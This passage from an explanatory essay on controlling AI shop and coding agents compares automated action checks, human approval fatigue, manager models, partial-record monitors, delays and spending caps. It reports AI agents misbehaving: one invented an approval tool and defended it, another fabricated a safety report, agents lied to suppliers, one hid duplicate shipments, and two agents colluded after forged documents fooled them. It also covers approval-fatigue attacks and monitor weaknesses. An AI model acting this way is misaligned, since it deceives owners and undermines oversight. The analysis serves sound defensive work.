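To raise the chance of finding at least one offensive design to 95%, someone would have to read about 16,000 designs, which would take 44 hours. On average, that sample would contain only three of the 100 offensive designs. Those three could be enough to find the others if the reader traced them to a bad verb and searched for other slogans that used it.

A sample with no bad entries is therefore only weak evidence that the full list has none. According to Scientific American's *Facebook’s Anti-Semitic Ad Categories Persisted after Promised Hate Speech Crackdown*, ProPublica downloaded more than 29,000 of Facebook's ad categories in 2016 and found none that were antisemitic. The sample was not random. Even in a random sample of that size, finding none would have been compatible with a rate as high as about one in 9,700 (the usual 95% limit, 3 ÷ 29,000), or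 about 310 bad terms among 3 million.

Choosing the sample by risk works much better. Suppose 80 of the 100 offensive shirts are among 30,000 whose slogans end in a word for a person, such as "Her" or "Them". A random sample of 1,000 from that group has a 93% chance of including at least one. The reader still reads 1,000 slogans, and the program that picks the group only has to recognise a pronoun. But this works only for risks that somebody has thought of, so it makes sense to keep part of the sample random.

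Anthropic applies the same principle to Claude Code, its tool in which an agent writes and runs software. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions such as reading a file run without a check. A fast filter screens riskier actions, and an LLM then takes a closer look at any that seem suspicious.

| Anthropic's test | Fast filter alone | With the careful check |
|---|---|---|
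| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The careful check removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The second row comes from only 52 real cases, so its percentages are rough.

### People who approve by habit

The arithmetic so far depends on reviewers recognising the bad items they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this. The company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, during each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, the automated check described above, blocked 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

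The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product. People protecting their own files might do better. But these limitations do not explain the decline during a session as easily, and that decline fits Bainbridge's warning about attention.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may pay more attention to a rare question about the whole task than to frequent questions about single commands.

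Other studies found similar habits. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions had gone through on automatic approval. In 31, the request had told users too little, for instance by displaying the name of a script but not what the script would do. (Some cases involved both.)

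Asking reviewers for approval less often may help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that attention is limited, so someone who gets five requests will read them all, but someone who gets 300 will approve a malicious one near the end without reading it. However, its results come from a model of a reviewer who gets tired, and Yan's experiment with 113 people had a less clear-cut result.

In Yan's study, participants with no software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the actions that an LLM referred to them. The third began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

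| Who decided | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An LLM, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people with standing rules set 81% of them to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The high approval rate may be partly a selection effect, because anyone who had chosen "never" got no request to refuse. But selection doesn't explain why the group blocked fewer unrequested actions overall. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel in control, although Yan found no reliable difference in how they rated their control.

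The experiment took about 11 minutes, so it is not a good test of fatigue, but it suggests that reducing the number of requests won't by itself make people more careful.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses. They point out that people tend to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A shop could therefore ask its reviewer to estimate a fair price before seeing the agent's price, though nobody seems to have tested this in a shop.

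Someone may also try to tire reviewers on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. A customer could try something similar by hiding one terrible order among 50 ordinary ones.

### Approving only purchases and emails

Andon Labs required a person to complete every purchase, so nobody received a MacBook for $5. The company reports that human review also stopped an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million had asked a vending-machine agent for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an enquiry about licensing some from MIT's computer science laboratory.

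A reviewer in this position gets few requests, and the bad ones can be easy to recognise. A repricer could use the same method by holding back only price changes above a certain size.

Human review prevents bad purchases only if the reviewer rejects them. Joanna Stern reports in her account of the experiment at *The Wall Street Journal*, republished by To Vima, that the PlayStation, the live fish and some bottles of wine all arrived at the newsroom. If a person was still completing the purchases, that person let all three through. The organisers may have wanted to see what would happen, since they were testing the agent.

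The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. An agent running on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that its software filled an Amazon basket and stopped at the final button, which a person had to click. No such tool existed, but when the employee questioned the claim, the agent gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs. Another agent, asked for a safety inspection report that did not exist, provided a link and a summary that listed no fire hazards.

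In both cases the agent's answer described the kind of oversight an owner would want, so an approval screen should take the item, its cost and the sale price directly from the ordering system.

Having a person approve purchases would miss much of what went wrong in these shops. An agent can promise a discount or lie to a supplier in an ordinary message, and a person who had to approve every message would soon be clicking through hundreds of requests again.

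### Procedures the agent has to follow

Anthropic considers required procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, among the most useful changes it made to Claudius. The company compared these procedures to bureaucracy, whose checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

The coffee experiment supports the idea, although Anthropic did not measure the effect separately. Models compared prices far more reliably when their instructions specified exactly what to compare.

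A repricer with a built-in price check runs that check every time, unless the check itself is faulty. An agent may forget a procedure that exists only as text, as Luna forgot its own attendance policy. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that all of Luna's important decisions so far had followed a prompt from a person.

Combining the agent with ordinary software would be safer than using either alone. The agent could look up what an item costs, and the software could refuse to send a quote until the agent had recorded a cost and its source. The agent might still record a false cost, but a person could check it against the source.

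### A second model as manager

Anthropic also tried to control Claudius by giving it a boss. Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent that later drew up the onion contract, set sales targets and had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. After its arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. That means it agreed to roughly eight requests in every nine. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both give up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part. Anthropic did not publish the amounts, but an invented example shows how the shop could have ended up worse off:

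| Invented figures | Before the CEO | After the CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $2 | 100 ($200) | 20 ($40) |
| Refunds of $10 | 20 ($200) | 60 ($600) |
| Revenue given up | $400 | $640 |

Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO, although an owner who looked only at discounts would have been very pleased.

Cash and the agents it managed as CEO agreed with each other too easily. Cash and Claudius sometimes chatted all night, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". The agents below Cash did not rebel, and in one deployment with the same kind of hierarchy, Andon Labs saw no agent overrule or sidestep its CEO in months of operation.

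In the newsroom, Cash ended the free snacks, and for a while Claudius refused to cut prices. Then a reporter, Katherine Long, gave Claudius forged documents in which a board of directors suspended Cash's authority and all profit-making. Claudius told Cash, who eventually accepted the suspension, and everything was free again.

Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many of the same blind spots. The effect can be calculated. If two models each make the wrong decision in a fraction *e* of cases, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then both are wrong in

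e² + r × e × (1 − e)

of cases. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.25 doubles that to 8%, and if they always fail together, it is 20% and the second model adds nothing.

The 0.25 comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which had 15 models from five families judge the same claims. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not remove their shared blind spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Choosing a manager from a different company should therefore help somewhat, but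 it does not replace an independent source of facts. None of these studies tested models supervising a shop.

### Monitors that see part of the record

Claude Code's automated check is also one Anthropic model judging another, but it did far better than Cash. One likely reason is its narrower job. It only has to decide whether to allow the next action, and it has no sales targets and doesn't chat with the agent.

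Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations and the results of its searches and commands from what the checker sees, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the removed material, the checker performed worse.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not authorise the agent to erase the work's history. A shop's monitor could make the same mistake if a customer asked for a "good deal" and the agent gave the item away.

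Andon Labs also gives its monitors only part of the record, but mainly to save money. Each monitor looks for obvious misconduct in a short run of messages that overlaps with the next run. Andon Labs says the monitors often can't verify whether an agent is telling the truth. If an agent tells a supplier in June that it has been paying $1.00 for a soda, the monitor may not see the May message with the invoice for $1.35.

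So a monitor can do better without the agent's arguments, but it has more trouble detecting lies if it lacks the facts. To find problems that develop slowly, Andon Labs periodically has a reasoning model read the whole history in large overlapping sections. Andon Labs also monitors notes that the agents are told nobody else can read. This monitoring might expose something like Grok 4.7's policy of hiding duplicate shipments, but only after the agent had acted on it.

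Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the test with paid testers because users chose between the two themselves and another model graded the harm.

### Delays, spending caps and refunds

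A delay gives people time to notice a mistake that every other check has missed. In EcommerceBytes after the penny sales, Shmuli Goldberg of Feedvisor advised sellers to ship their own goods instead of using Amazon's warehouses, so they would have time to check prices.

The value of a delay before shipping depends on how quickly someone notices the error. Suppose a shop receives 1,600 bad orders an hour, loses £10 on each, and the owner discovers the problem after three hours. If the goods ship at once, the shop loses £48,000. A two-hour delay reduces the loss to £16,000, and a four-hour delay prevents it. The shop could delay only orders at unusual prices, so that most customers would not have to wait.

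Delays should work equally well for agents, since a warehouse can hold an order whatever software accepted it. They don't help with mistakes nobody notices, such as eBay's wasted advertising. Some purchases also can't be undone, and although the newsroom returned its PlayStation, it still has the live fish.

A spending cap limits the damage even if nobody is watching. It does not cover goods that an agent gives away from stock, or harm that involves no spending, such as sending spam to job seekers. A cap on suspicious attempts could cover some of these cases. If the automated check blocks Claude Code three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the tool goes back to asking a person. A shop's system could likewise ask a person after an agent's third attempt to sell below cost.

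### The measures ranked by evidence

The table ranks measures by the strength of the evidence that they reduce harm, so a well-studied measure with poor results is near the bottom. Price limits rank fairly high even without a trial on agents, because their effect on a single price can be calculated. The order is a judgement, especially in the middle, where most of the evidence comes from a few incidents.

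| Measure | Best evidence that it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check of each risky action | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a test with 1,053 people | The developer tested its own product, on coding |
| Delays and cancellation | Prevented most of the possible losses in the penny sales | Someone must notice in time |
| Human approval of purchases and emails | Stopped the $5 MacBooks and the email to MIT | Leaves out discounts, promises and lies |
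| Price limits and spending caps | Arithmetic, and the losses when limits were missing | Credit and refunds can get around them |
| Required procedures | Anthropic's own assessment | An agent can forget them |
| Approved lists and blocklists | Facebook's reduction of 3 million terms to 5,000 | Too narrow for special orders, or soon out of date |
| Sampling by risk | Arithmetic, and Anthropic's two-stage filter | Misses risks that nobody expected |
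| A second model as manager | Fewer discounts, but more refunds and credits | Shares the agent's blind spots |
| Human approval of everything | Blocked 60% of unrequested actions in a short experiment, but 14% of dangerous commands in a larger one | People tire and approve by habit |
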